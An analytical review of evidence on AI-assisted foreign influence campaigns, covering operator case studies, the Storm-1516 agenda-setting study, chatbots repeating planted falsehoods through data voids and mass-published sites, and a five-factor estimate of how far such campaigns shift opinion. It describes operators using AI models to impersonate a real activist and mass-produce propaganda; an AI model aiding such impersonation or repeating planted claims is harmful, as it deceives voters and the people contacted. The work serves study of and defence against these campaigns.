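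| Turkish technology firm working in Malaysia | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | No evidence of spread into real communities | 2 |
| Iranian opposition network | Conversations, synthetic spokespeople and Instagram accounts | Its own media and supporting accounts | 2 |
| One operator in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | 1 |
| Four people supplying Russian state media | Articles, captions and broadcast scripts | State outlets; one matching Telegram post had about 2,000 views | Not rated |

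The operations in this table that published more did not generally reach more people. The French agency published nearly 9,000 articles in about 20 languages and had almost no readers, while a single operator in the Central African Republic could put propaganda on the radio every day. Anthropic concludes that operations reached the most real people when state media distributed the material. These outlets had audiences long before they used AI, and the broadcasters that shifted opinion in earlier studies also had existing audiences.

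Reach figures can also be fake. The Turkish firm's software let users choose how many artificial views each target should receive, and one request was for a million views on the Malaysian prime minister's account. The firm's dashboard recorded millions of views for another senior official, but Anthropic could not verify them. A client might mistake such views for public interest when the firm's own accounts produced them.

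The Iranian opposition network's conversations most closely resembled those that changed people's opinions in experiments. Its operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and chat about politics with his contacts. The contacts apparently did not know they were talking with an AI-assisted account. A trusted acquaintance may well be more persuasive than an unknown chatbot, but the known audience was small. The operators compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people and sent a false news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. Nobody has reported what those people believed before or afterwards.

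### The network of 200,000 accounts on X

Large account totals can be even less informative than article counts. In August 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reports that about 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy, blaming data centres for higher electricity bills and strain on the power grid.

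X disclosed the size of the network but gave no figures for views or engagement, and it did not explain what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. We therefore cannot tell from the announcement how many people the network reached or whether it changed their opinions. Many Americans already had similar complaints about data centres, so a rise in opposition would not show that the accounts had caused it.

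A similar campaign certainly used a language model. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators, probably Chinese, who used ChatGPT to write posts criticising American data centres. They also invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States, and asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage accounts on several platforms.

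For comparison, *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) describes six fake networks, three linked to China and three to Iran, that targeted the 2022 American midterm elections. Data that Twitter gave outside researchers showed that the networks had posted 705,864 tweets, and that 592,333 of them (84 per cent) received no likes. A few posts did far better than the rest, including one with 31,303 engagements. DiResta, who worked on the analysis, concludes that the networks largely failed to achieve meaningful reach, and warns against treating evidence of effort as evidence of impact.

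### GoLaxy's alleged personas

The most advanced system described so far comes from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, but the evidence about it is among the least certain. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* reports that internal company documents leaked to researchers at Vanderbilt University describe personas that adapt their messages to particular audiences and try to avoid detection. The documents also indicate that GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders.

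GoLaxy allegedly used personas before Taiwan's 2024 election and to answer critics of Hong Kong's national security law. The company denies the claims, and Axios could not verify the documents. Even if they are genuine, they don't show how many people the personas reached or persuaded. The documents mention a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but DeepSeek released its first such model months after Taiwan voted in January 2024, so any personas in that election must have used something else.

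Companies that sell influence also have reason to exaggerate. The Turkish firm advertised its Malaysian system as "military-grade", but Anthropic found no evidence that it had spread into real communities. As of November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of a campaign like the one described in the GoLaxy documents (*Cheap Tricks*, 2025).

### Quality and the 2026 midterms

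In a review for Graphika, a company that investigates online networks, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy examined well-documented campaigns. They found that AI had increased the speed and scale of production, but quality remained low and few real users engaged. Operators published websites with AI instructions left in the text and videos in which the presenters' lips did not match their words. One Chinese network disguised articles from the state broadcaster CGTN as independent news, but left the CGTN logo on some pictures.

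That finding is a year old, and quality has probably improved since. Editors evidently found the articles by Iran's invented journalists good enough to publish. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, October 2026) argues that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion remains in question.

Evidence from the American midterm elections of November 2026 mostly covers what operators could or did produce. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, an American policy institute. Six chatbots all refused to endorse false claims about elections. But every tool the researchers asked for fake election material produced something convincing, such as a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. In October, two of the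 tools made it easier to produce such material than they had in the spring, while ChatGPT had switched to cartoons.

These tests show that an operator could easily have made such fakes, but not that voters saw or believed them. The Iranian operation was active until the month before the vote and dealt partly with American politics, but its social media comments drew little attention. In Jackson and Hendrix's *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026), published a month after the vote, Jackson names the midterms among the places where disinformation is "alive and well", which describes its activity rather than its effect on votes.

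### Does little engagement mean little effect?

People can read a post, and even change their minds, without liking or sharing it. The fact that hardly anyone responds to AI personas therefore doesn't show that they don't work, though that is the usual conclusion from this record. If each of the 592,333 tweets without likes had 20 human readers (an illustrative figure), people would have read them nearly 12 million times.

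Shadow Play, a pro-China network of at least 30 YouTube channels, collected 120 million views on videos with AI voiceovers, yet Sadek and Fulde-Hardy judge that the videos failed to gain organic engagement. Some of the views may have been artificial, but if most were real, a count of comments and shares would badly understate the audience. The researchers also note that a French government agency credited CopyCop, a Russian network, with very high visibility, even though its posts received minimal engagement.

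Some operations also had little time to succeed. Anthropic can often see a campaign while the operators are still planning it, and it stopped several before they had built an audience. This may partly explain the French agency's low engagement. The IRA, by comparison, had about two years to build its American accounts before the 2016 election.

Investigators may also mostly catch the crudest campaigns. Leftover AI instructions and misplaced logos are the kind of mistake that gets an operation caught. Suppose that 80 of 100 campaigns are crude and 20 are skilled, and that investigators find 60 per cent of the crude ones but only 10 per cent of the skilled ones. They will know of 48 crude campaigns and 2 skilled ones, so skilled campaigns will make up 4 per cent of the known cases but 20 per cent of the total.

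Other biases work in the opposite direction, because a campaign with a large audience has more people who might report it, and companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse. If even these had small audiences, the cases it detected but left out were probably no more successful. The known record therefore probably makes campaigns look clumsier than they are, but it is less clear that it understates their audiences.

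### What the companies and researchers can't see

Each company sees only part of an operation. Anthropic can see what people ask Claude to write, but relies on public sources to learn what happens after publication. X can see its own accounts but not the same operator's work on Telegram. The operator in Bangladesh had Claude write 1,500 image prompts. Claude could not produce images, so another company's model probably made them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models.

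Sharing information helps AI companies find some operations. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI passed on a tip about a repeat offender on its own platform. But no AI company monitors an operator who runs an open model on private computers. This may be the most important gap in the record, because a careful operator has good reason to work that way.

Outside researchers have also lost much of their access. DiResta and her colleagues at the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of fake networks between 2019 and 2024, often using data that platforms had released after removing the accounts. She describes the takedown X announced in August 2026 as its first public one in years. Axios reports that the American government has also cut the offices at the FBI, the State Department and its cybersecurity agency that exchanged information about foreign campaigns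 with companies. A lack of published evidence of successful campaigns is less reassuring than it was in 2020, because fewer people can find any.

### The traces of a large campaign

The best reply to these doubts is that a campaign large enough to move a country's opinion should be hard to hide. Suppose an operator wants to shift the average opinion of 50 million adults by one scale point. If a message moves its readers by 3 points, almost 17 million people must read it. Many of them would talk about it, and journalists and rival campaigns would have good reason to ask where it came from.

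Researchers can look for such traces even with limited data. In an interview with Jackson and Hendrix, Patrick Warren of Clemson University explains how he and his colleagues tracked invented stories about Ukraine's president. They counted posts on X that mentioned the president alongside a word such as "yacht", before and after a story about a yacht appeared. The earlier count was close to zero, so the rise showed how much of the conversation the story took up. Most of the work required only post counts, which commercial monitoring services still provide.

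This method works less well when personas repeat a common complaint. If real users write 50,000 posts a day about electricity prices and personas add 1,000, the total rises by 2 per cent, which would be lost in the ordinary daily variation. But the personas' posts would also be a small part of what people read about the subject, so the campaign would be unlikely to have much influence on the debate.

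The argument is weaker for local and private campaigns. A few dozen personas could dominate discussion of a town's planning dispute without showing up in any national count, much as the Zurich accounts went unnoticed by the moderators of a single forum. Private conversations, like those with the Iranian activist's contacts, leave no public posts to count. Opinion polls would not reveal a shift in local opinion either, because few towns have regular polls and a typical survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

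## Can a campaign have effects without changing anyone's mind?

A campaign can change what people talk about without changing what they think, and a study of Russian stories about Ukraine's president has measured this effect. A campaign might also mislead politicians, weaken trust in elections or get false stories into chatbots' answers. Most of these effects still require someone to believe something new. There is some evidence for each, but nobody has shown that they matter more than persuasion.

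### How an invented story enters the conversation

Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian-aligned campaign that produces fake news stories. NewsGuard (2026), which rates the reliability of news sites, describes it as a reported offshoot of the IRA. Bloomberg counted more than 190 Storm-1516 stories since August 2023, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026).

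The campaign relies on narrative laundering, in which an invented story is planted and passed through intermediaries until real users repeat it. The Economist's *The lies behind Olena Zelenska’s $1.1m Cartier haul* traces one example. A site called NetAfrique cited a video as evidence that the Ukrainian president's wife had bought the jewellery. Other African sites picked up the story, and it first appeared in English as a paid "sponsored post" in the Nation, a Nigerian publication. Russian outlets then cited the Nation, which shares its name with a well-known American magazine. DC Weekly, which looks like an American news site, spread the story further. By then, a reader would have had to follow several links to discover how little evidence supported it.

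### Eleven stories about luxury goods

*State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026) tracked 11 such stories that Storm-1516 released between July 2023 and December 2024. All of them claimed that Volodymyr Zelenskyy or his wife, Olena Zelenska, had bought something extravagant, such as a yacht, a French vineyard or a Bugatti. To trace each story, the researchers calculated the share of X posts containing the couple's name that also contained the story's distinctive keywords, such as "Cartier".

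The baseline is each story's average share over the four weeks before its release. In simplified form, the researchers' equation is

*share* = *a* + *B* + *e*

where *a* is the story's own baseline, *B* the average rise in a given week after release and *e* whatever is left over. If "Bugatti" appeared in 0.1 per cent of posts about Zelenskyy beforehand and 8.1 per cent in the first week, that story's rise is 8 percentage points. The researchers did the same for posts alleging corruption of any kind and for Google searches.

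| Time | Posts with the story's keywords | Posts alleging corruption | Searches with the story's keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks before | under 0.1% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| First week | +7.6 points | +6.8 | +5.3 |
| Second week | +0.9 | −0.6 | +2.5 |
| Third week | +1.6 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| Fourth week | +0.3 | +2.0 | +0.4 |
| Fifth week | +0.3 | +0.7 | +0.3 |

All three first-week rises are statistically significant, as are the second-week rise in keywords and the second- and third-week rises in searches. Linvill rounds the main result to 8 per cent in the interview with Jackson and Hendrix. X users wrote about 75,000 posts a day about the couple, so a typical story would have accounted for about 40,000 posts in its first week.

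The middle column addresses two problems with the keyword count. The count includes posts that call the yacht story a lie, and talk of yachts might have replaced other accusations rather than added to them. The researchers therefore had a language model sort 40,000 randomly chosen posts into those that alleged corruption, those that debunked such claims and those that did neither. Allegations rose from about 10 per cent of posts to 17 per cent, so the stories added to the talk of corruption. The model missed about two-fifths of the allegations that human readers found in a test sample, so these percentages are less reliable than the increase.

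The campaign very likely caused people to suddenly write about Zelenskyy and Cartier. It is less certain that it caused the wider rise in talk about corruption, because operators choose when to release a story. If they wait until aid to Ukraine is already in the news, some of the increase would have happened anyway.

The effect was also brief. Over the full 78 weeks, the 11 stories raised the average share of posts alleging corruption only from roughly 10 per cent to 11. Warren and colleagues suggest that if all of Storm-1516's stories performed as well, the campaign influenced 7 to 10 per cent of the discussion of its targeted topics throughout the period. But the targets kept changing, and even if all 21 known stories about the Zelenskyys had matched the 11 in the study, they would have made up only about 3 per cent of posts about the couple over the 78 weeks.

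### Why a share of posts is not a share of people

Suppose that 1,000 people each write one post about Zelenskyy in an ordinary week, and 100 of them call him corrupt. The next week a yacht story appears. Everyone posts as before, but 84 of the 100 critics also write a second post about the yacht. The share of posts alleging corruption rises from 10 per cent to 17 per cent (184 of 1,084). This matches the rise in the study, although nobody has changed their mind and there are no new critics.

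The search data help show that real people were interested. Fake accounts can fill X with posts, but they have little reason to search Google, and the searchers probably included many people who never post about Ukraine. However, Google publishes the relative popularity of searches, not their number. Someone who searches for Zelenskyy's yacht may be checking a story they doubt, and may end up more certain that it is false.

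### Paid influencers and automated personas

The study does not test automated personas. Warren and colleagues report that Viginum, a French government unit that monitors foreign interference, analysed 77 Storm-1516 stories and found that paid influencers did most of the spreading, with no sign of widespread bot networks. The study's results were similar or stronger without the fifth of accounts that had the fewest followers, which are more likely to be bots.

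Meduza reports that one X account, Johnny Midnight, published almost 60 of the stories and has more than 630,000 followers. Its owner is unknown. Language models may play some part in the network, since OpenAI traced some model-written posts to this account and others like it. But according to gnidaproject's *Disinformation update*, those posts did not resemble a typical Storm-1516 story.

An operator with thousands of new personas would first have to find them an audience, whereas an influencer already has one. Personas are more useful at the start of the process, as invented sources, and one convincing persona is enough for that. In *Full spectrum propaganda explained*, from Georgetown's McCourt School, Renée DiResta describes Russian state-linked media quoting tweets as evidence from supposed journalists whom troll factories had created.

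### Politicians who mistake posts for public opinion

Linvill argues that changing the conversation can be as powerful as changing minds, because policymakers may mistake the conversation for public opinion. Warren and colleagues cite earlier research on Twitter, which found that legislators were more likely to follow the public's choice of topics than to lead it, and that they responded most to their own supporters.

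Politicians have repeated Storm-1516's stories. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress, linked to the yacht story soon after it appeared and used it to attack aid to Ukraine. Vice President JD Vance has repeated another. But Greene already opposed the aid, and a politician may share a useful story without knowing or guessing how many voters believe it. Congress also approved a large aid package in April 2024, in the middle of the study period, though only after months of delay.

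Warren and colleagues did not test whether the stories misled officials. A direct test would be to ask legislators or their staff, before and after a story spread, what share of their voters thought Zelenskyy was corrupt, and compare the answers with polls. If the estimates rose while the polls stayed flat, that would support the theory. The campaign would still have to change minds, but far fewer of them, and misleading ten undecided legislators is easier than persuading a million voters.

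### What people believe about interference

Public reaction to an operation can have effects separate from those of its messages. If voters believe that foreign trolls decided an election, they may trust the result less, even if the trolls had no effect on the vote.

Experiments suggest that a campaign can have effects without changing anyone's mind. *Public opinion and foreign electoral intervention* reports that news of even modest foreign interference divided Americans along party lines. They were more likely to lose faith in democracy when the foreign power had helped the other party than when it had helped their own. News of interference may also affect allies. Defense One (2023) describes an experiment in which Japanese respondents read about Russian interference in the 2016 US election. They became less confident that the United States would defend Japan, but only if they also read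 that experts no longer thought American democracy was working well. Doubts about American democracy therefore seem to have mattered more than the interference itself.

Like many of the persuasion experiments, these say little about how long the effect lasts.

In real elections, domestic politicians probably affect trust far more than foreign operators do. Open Measures' *After the Vote*, a review of social media around the November 2026 midterms, describes thousands of accounts that treated power cuts and faulty machines as signs of fraud. The rumours faded quickly after President Trump said he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. His later posts casting doubt on voting machines had not gained wide attention by late November, so followers don't simply repeat whatever a leader says. But it is hard to see how a network of fake accounts could have influenced the earlier rumours as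 much.

### Chatbots and the Talarico video

A planted story can also reach people through a chatbot's answer. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted a video in which a supposed former student falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. Researchers linked the video, which was probably AI-generated, to Storm-1516. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video had more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account.

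The next morning, NewsGuard found that Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, were all repeating the false claim. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the claim. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's article, argues that this gave the story "the authority of an answer rather than a post". She adds that Storm-1516 may have benefited by accident.

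Nobody has reported how many people asked a chatbot about Talarico or whether the answers affected any votes. Someone who asks whether a candidate has been accused of misconduct has probably already heard the rumour, so the chatbot was more likely to confirm the story than to introduce it. That could still matter, because the people asking were trying to check whether the rumour was true.

The false answers appeared when there was little else for the chatbots to find. Researchers call a subject a data void when people are searching for it but reliable sources have published little or nothing about it. Test results are very different depending on whether the tests include data voids.

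In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six popular chatbots 30 questions about 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. They failed less often than ordinary search results, which failed less often than the AI summaries on search pages. But NewsGuard had already published or prepared a fact-check of every falsehood, and some of the falsehoods were seven months old.

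GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, on which Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 per cent of answers. Neither figure is a general error rate, but together they suggest that chatbots are fairly reliable on well-known falsehoods and much less so on obscure or very recent ones. The Talarico video was almost a day old when the chatbots repeated its claim.

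Older tests also found false information in chatbots' answers. NewsGuard's yearly audit recorded it in 18 per cent of answers in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). The rate rose partly because the 2024 chatbots refused many more questions about news and politics. In the 2025 audit, six chatbots repeated a false claim that the leader of Moldova's parliament had insulted Moldovans, as Euronews (2025) reports.

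Volume could help an operator most when the target is a chatbot, because a page can influence a chatbot even if no person reads it. Lawfare describes the Pravda network, about 150 Russian-backed news sites that publish tens of thousands of articles a week, apparently more for search engines and AI models than for people. In an early test, leading chatbots repeated the network's claims a third of the time. However, such a network needs websites rather than personas.

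### Do these routes matter more than persuasion?

The studies that found no change in attitudes among people exposed to Russian trolls compared people who received the original posts with people who didn't. As Warren and colleagues point out, if a story spreads widely, the second group hears it too, from friends or the news. Suppose that hearing a story moves people by 2 scale points, and that everyone who follows the fake account hears it, along with 80 per cent of everyone else. The followers move by 2 points and the others by an average of 1.6. Comparing the groups would show an effect of only 0.4 points, although the story has moved the whole population by more than 1.6 points on average.

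This is a reason to think that researchers have underestimated persuasion, but it applies only to stories that spread widely, and few of the IRA's posts did.

No comparable evidence supports the claim that the other routes matter more. The agenda effect is well measured, but in posts, and a 7.6-point share of posts cannot be directly compared with a 2-point change in opinion. To compare them, researchers would need to measure how both affect the same outcome, such as a vote on aid. Until somebody does, the claim is plausible mainly where a few people make the decision, or where a story breaks too late for anyone to check it.

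### What would count as failure?

An influence operation can easily be described so that any result counts as a success: persuasion if opinion moves, a change of subject if it doesn't, and distrust if only journalists discuss it. During the midterms, videos linked to Storm-1516 attacked two Democratic Senate candidates, Talarico and Sherrod Brown of Ohio. The Democrats then did better than the polls had predicted and won both chambers of Congress. An analyst could still call the campaign a success by saying that its real aim was division.

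A claim of success is worth testing only if its author says in advance what would count against it.

| Claimed effect | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| People talk more about a topic | The share of posts stays at its baseline, or rises only among the operator's own accounts |
| Officials misjudge the public | Their estimates of public opinion are as accurate as before |
| Trust in elections falls | People who learn of the operation trust the result as much as people who don't |
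| Chatbots mislead voters | They reject the story from the first day, or hardly anyone asks |

The Storm-1516 study passes this test, because the keyword shares could have stayed near zero. But it covers only stories that investigators had already noticed. If the campaign released stories that nobody shared, some may be missing from the record, in which case the average across all its stories would be lower than 7.6 points.

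View counts are a poor measure of a campaign's effects. NewsGuard reports that 34 false claims about France and Germany drew 274 million views on X, but a Bloomberg investigation quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) found that Russian operators have used bots to inflate the views of fake videos. The Talarico video's 850,000 views may also be inflated. Hybrid CoE's *The impact of Kremlin disinformation* (2024) lists repetition of a narrative as one indicator of success. Repetition is a better measure than views if it excludes people paid by the operator.

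### Exaggerated warnings and the cost of silence

If distrust is one of the operators' aims, people who exaggerate the operators' power may be helping them. Warren and colleagues quote a Foreign Affairs article in which Belogolova and others warn that a fixation on foreign disinformation can lead people to dismiss dissenters as "merely parroting foreign spies".

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, tested two kinds of warning about disinformation on Americans. A warning that stressed the dangers without qualification made people see a greater threat and increased their support for heavy restrictions on online speech. A balanced account lowered the perceived threat and did not increase support for restrictions. People who saw a greater threat also tended to be less satisfied with democracy, but this correlation may arise because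 dissatisfied people are readier to believe in the threat. Other experiments have had mixed results on whether alarming messages lower satisfaction with democracy.

But saying nothing also has drawbacks. The Brown video used the name and photograph of Haya Akbik, one of Brown's former interns, who told the Associated Press that the claims attributed to her were "completely made up". She needed someone to say publicly that they were false. The American cybersecurity agency CISA had identified some videos as Russian in earlier elections, but did not respond when reporters asked about these two, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). Copies were still circulating after X removed the originals.

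The wording of a warning can reduce the harm. Scientific American reports experiments in which Americans and Brazilians read facts about how officials keep elections secure. In a follow-up with 2,000 people, these messages worked best without an added warning about conspiracy theories, and belief in false statements fell from 19.5 per cent to 12.3 per cent. A useful notice about a fake video would likewise include what is false, how investigators know and how far it has spread, without suggesting that the video might decide the election.

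Corrections seem to make little difference to the conversation on X. Fact-checkers quickly examined nearly all of the 11 stories about the Zelenskyys, but posts alleging corruption still outnumbered posts debunking the allegations by more than 27 to 1. Corrections may do more to improve chatbots' answers. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich told NPR that AI tools make more mistakes when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce, and Wack and other researchers have found that fact-checks in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers. Fact-checks of a video released two weeks before an election come too late to be included in training, but a chatbot that searches the web can use an article published that morning.

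## How large a shift should be expected from a large campaign today?

A large automated campaign in a national election would probably move average opinion by a few hundredths of a scale point, or by a few tenths if almost all conditions favored it. The estimate is small mainly because few people reply to messages from strangers, so even persuasive conversations would reach only a small share of voters. In a small town voting on an unfamiliar question, the same methods might move the margin by about 1 percentage point. These estimates are rough because nobody has measured the shifts directly, and the figures multiplied to produce them come from different studies in different settings.

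### The five factors

The estimate multiplies five quantities:

*average shift* = *R* × *E* × *I* × *K* × *C*

*R* is the share of the public that the campaign reaches, and *E* is the share of those people who engage with it. *I* is the immediate effect on those who engage, in scale points. *K* is retention, and *C* is the share of the effect that rival messages do not cancel.

Suppose a campaign reaches everyone and 2 per cent of them hold a conversation with one of its personas. Suppose also that the conversation moves them by 3 points and that a third of that shift remains on election day. The public average would then move by 0.02 × 3 × 1/3, or 0.02 points, before any cancelling.

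Few votes would change as a result. In a divided electorate like the one described earlier, where only a tenth of voters are between 20 and 80 on the scale, about 3 in every 100,000 voters would switch, which would move the margin by about 7 votes. By comparison, Trump won Michigan in 2016 by about 200 votes per 100,000.

The formula leaves out the effect of people repeating to others what a persona told them. It also assumes each person has only one conversation, although a persona can contact the same person again. Both omissions could make the true figure larger.

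### How many people reply

American campaigns now openly use language models to text voters, and the response rates give some idea of *E*. Marty Santalucia, whose firm Vector Political sells the service, says in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that about 5 to 10 per cent of people reply, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts. So about 0.5 to 2 per cent of recipients have an exchange of that length.

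A campaign in Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election had a similar response. Wisconsin Public Radio reports that Defend Our Courts used a virtual assistant to text voters the group had identified as undecided, offering to answer questions about Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate. According to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*, the assistant messaged more than 1 million voters and had more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks. Taylor won by a large margin. If 5% of those conversations had each won a vote, they would have added about 500 votes.

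Academics who advertised a chatbot on Facebook's parent company, Meta, got much the same rate, even though they offered people $1 to talk.

| Campaign | Approached | Conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector Political, 2026 | 2.5 million texts | 20,000 to 30,000 | about 1% |
| Wisconsin Supreme Court election | over 1 million voters | over 10,000 | about 1% |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | 8,253 viewers | 73 | 0.9% |

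Firms that sell conversations have no reason to understate how many they get. But the first row gives the rate per text, so if each voter received two texts, the rate per person would be twice as high. The academics counted any exchange in which the user wrote at least two statements. That minimum requires far less engagement than the 14 minutes people typically spent in the most recent experiments.

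The worked case therefore assumes a campaign that reaches every adult in the country and gets about twice the usual response. Ethan Porter, who studies disinformation at George Washington University, told The Spokesman-Review that, outside experiments, it would be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots". But Santalucia says that a few people talk to his firm's program for hours.

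A covert persona might get a response rate above 1 per cent, because it can reply to people who have just posted an opinion and may want an argument, instead of texting strangers. The Zurich accounts on Reddit did this, but on a forum whose users had asked for replies. Published reports on real covert campaigns don't give a response rate, which is the most important number missing from the estimate.

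### People who go to a chatbot themselves

An operator could also try to influence the answers that ordinary chatbots give, which users have already chosen to read. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 American adults in mid-October. About half of adults use chatbots, but only 8 per cent said they were using them for information about the midterms.

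Most of these people probably wanted facts. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes Jonathan Nagler of New York University's analysis of two collections of chatbot queries. Between 5 and 18 per cent of the queries were political, and users asked factual questions, such as when the election was, much more often than they asked whom to vote for.

The 8 per cent is a rough upper limit on the audience for a story planted in a chatbot's answers, because most users would never ask about that story. It does not include the probably far larger number of people who read the AI summaries above search results.

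### Effect, retention and rivals

The immediate effect, *I*, depends heavily on the subject. Science News reports that conversations in the American presidential experiment moved people who preferred the other candidate by about 2 to 4 points. The shift was about 10 points in Canada and Poland, and about 13 for the newest models on British policy questions.

These figures are probably too high for people outside paid surveys. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared chatbot conversations with survey participants to those with people who had clicked on the Meta advertisements. The survey participants were easier to persuade or more willing to engage. The researchers also found no difference in persuasion between chatbots that posed as human and those that didn't, either immediately or five weeks later. Posing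 as human may get a persona more replies, but it probably doesn't make each conversation more persuasive.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, retention (*K*) of the effect on candidate preference was about a third after more than a month. On policy questions, 14 per cent of the effect remained after about ten months. Retention can also vary between questions in the same experiment. In one of the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants rose by about 13 percentage points immediately and was still up by about 5 a month later, a retention of 38 per cent. On an average of three related questions, retention was 57 per cent.

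There is hardly any evidence about *C*, which is 1 if nobody answers the campaign and 0 if a rival wins back everything. As a rough illustration, estimates from the study that removed political ads from Facebook in 2020 imply that Republican ads gained enough votes to cancel about 57 per cent of the Democrats' gain, which would make *C* 0.43. But both gains could be due to chance, so *C* could have almost any value. It could even be negative if voters discovered the campaign and turned against the side it supported.

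### Changing one factor at a time

Each row below changes one number in the worked case and keeps the rest.

| Change to the worked case | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.020 |
| The campaign reaches a fifth of the public | 0.004 |
| 1% hold a conversation, as in the text campaigns | 0.010 |
| 8% hold a conversation | 0.080 |
| The immediate effect is 13 points, as on policy questions | 0.087 |
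| 14% of the effect remains | 0.008 |
| People vote the same day, so all of it remains | 0.060 |
| Rivals cancel 57% of the effect | 0.009 |

No single change brings the shift to a tenth of a point. Making all the favourable changes together gives 0.08 × 13 × 1, or 1.04 points. This would require 8 per cent of the public to talk with a persona on the day of the vote and to be as easy to persuade as paid volunteers discussing a policy. If they talked a month earlier and kept a third of the effect, the shift would be 0.35 points.

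If 2 per cent of people talk to a persona and a third of the effect remains, shifting average opinion by 1 point would require each conversation to move a person by 150 points on a 100-point scale, which is impossible however persuasive the model is. If each conversation moves a person by 3 points and a third of that remains, every adult in the country would have to hold one to produce the same 1-point shift.

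If a conversation shifts opinion by 13 points and a third of that effect lasts, 23 per cent of adults would have to talk to a persona to move the average by one point. In the United States, this is about 60 million people. At a response rate of 1 per cent, the operator would have to send 6 billion texts, or 23 for every adult, and each reply would have to come from a different person. One woman in Ohio told NPR that she already gets up to five political texts a day and feels "super, super annoyed" by them, so the response rate would probably fall long before the operator had sent that many.

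### A local ballot measure

Several factors change at once in a small contest. In a hypothetical town, 8,000 people will vote on a new bypass. Half of them read the same local Facebook group, where an operator runs a few dozen personas in the last weeks before the vote. These figures are all illustrative.

Of the 4,000 voters who read the group, 10 per cent talk with a persona. They know little about the bypass and have no party to guide them, so the conversation moves them by 10 points. The other 3,600 only read the comments and move by 1 point. Two-thirds of each effect remains on polling day, and nobody organises a reply.

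The average voter then moves by about 0.6 points, 30 times as far as in the national case. Votes are also easier to change, because fewer people hold strong opinions on an unfamiliar question. If opinions are spread evenly across the scale, about 27 of the people who talked and 24 of those who only read would switch sides, which would move the margin by about 100 votes out of 8,000.

A response rate of 10 per cent is ten times what the text campaigns got. At 1 per cent, there would be only 40 conversations, and nearly all of the 58-vote change in the margin would come from people who only read the comments. At either rate, the operator could change the result only in a close race. But the operator would need at most 400 conversations instead of millions, and a town may have no local newspaper to notice them.

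### The cost of a persuaded voter

The 2025 study by Chen and colleagues is the most careful attempt to include the cost of getting people's attention. The researchers ran two survey experiments with more than 10,000 Americans, using two Claude models now long out of date. The chatbots were about as persuasive as videos made by people, including real campaign ads. The researchers then worked out what each method would cost outside a survey.

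The researchers assumed that if 100 people each had a conversation with a chatbot, it would win 5 supporters after about a month, as in the first experiment. They therefore divided the cost of a conversation by 0.05 to get the cost of one persuaded voter.

| How people came to the chatbot | Cost of a conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
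| Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid survey site | $2.39 | $48 |

For comparison, the researchers used YouTube ads that viewers cannot skip, at 5 cents per view. The survey effect was again 5 people per 100, but viewers at home pay less attention than survey participants, so the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would remain in real life. The median answer was 14 per cent, and the range was 1 to 60. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1 per cent, so an ad would persuade 5 people per 10,000 views, at a cost of $100 per person persuaded.

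The chatbot seems cheaper largely because of that choice. The researchers defend it by pointing out that real campaigns have often had minimal effects and that experts tend to overestimate persuasion, but they applied no discount to the chatbot. If 14 per cent of the ads' survey effect survives, as the median expert estimated, the cost of persuading a voter by ad falls to about $7, far below the chatbot figures. The ads are cheaper as long as at least about 2 per cent of their survey effect survives.

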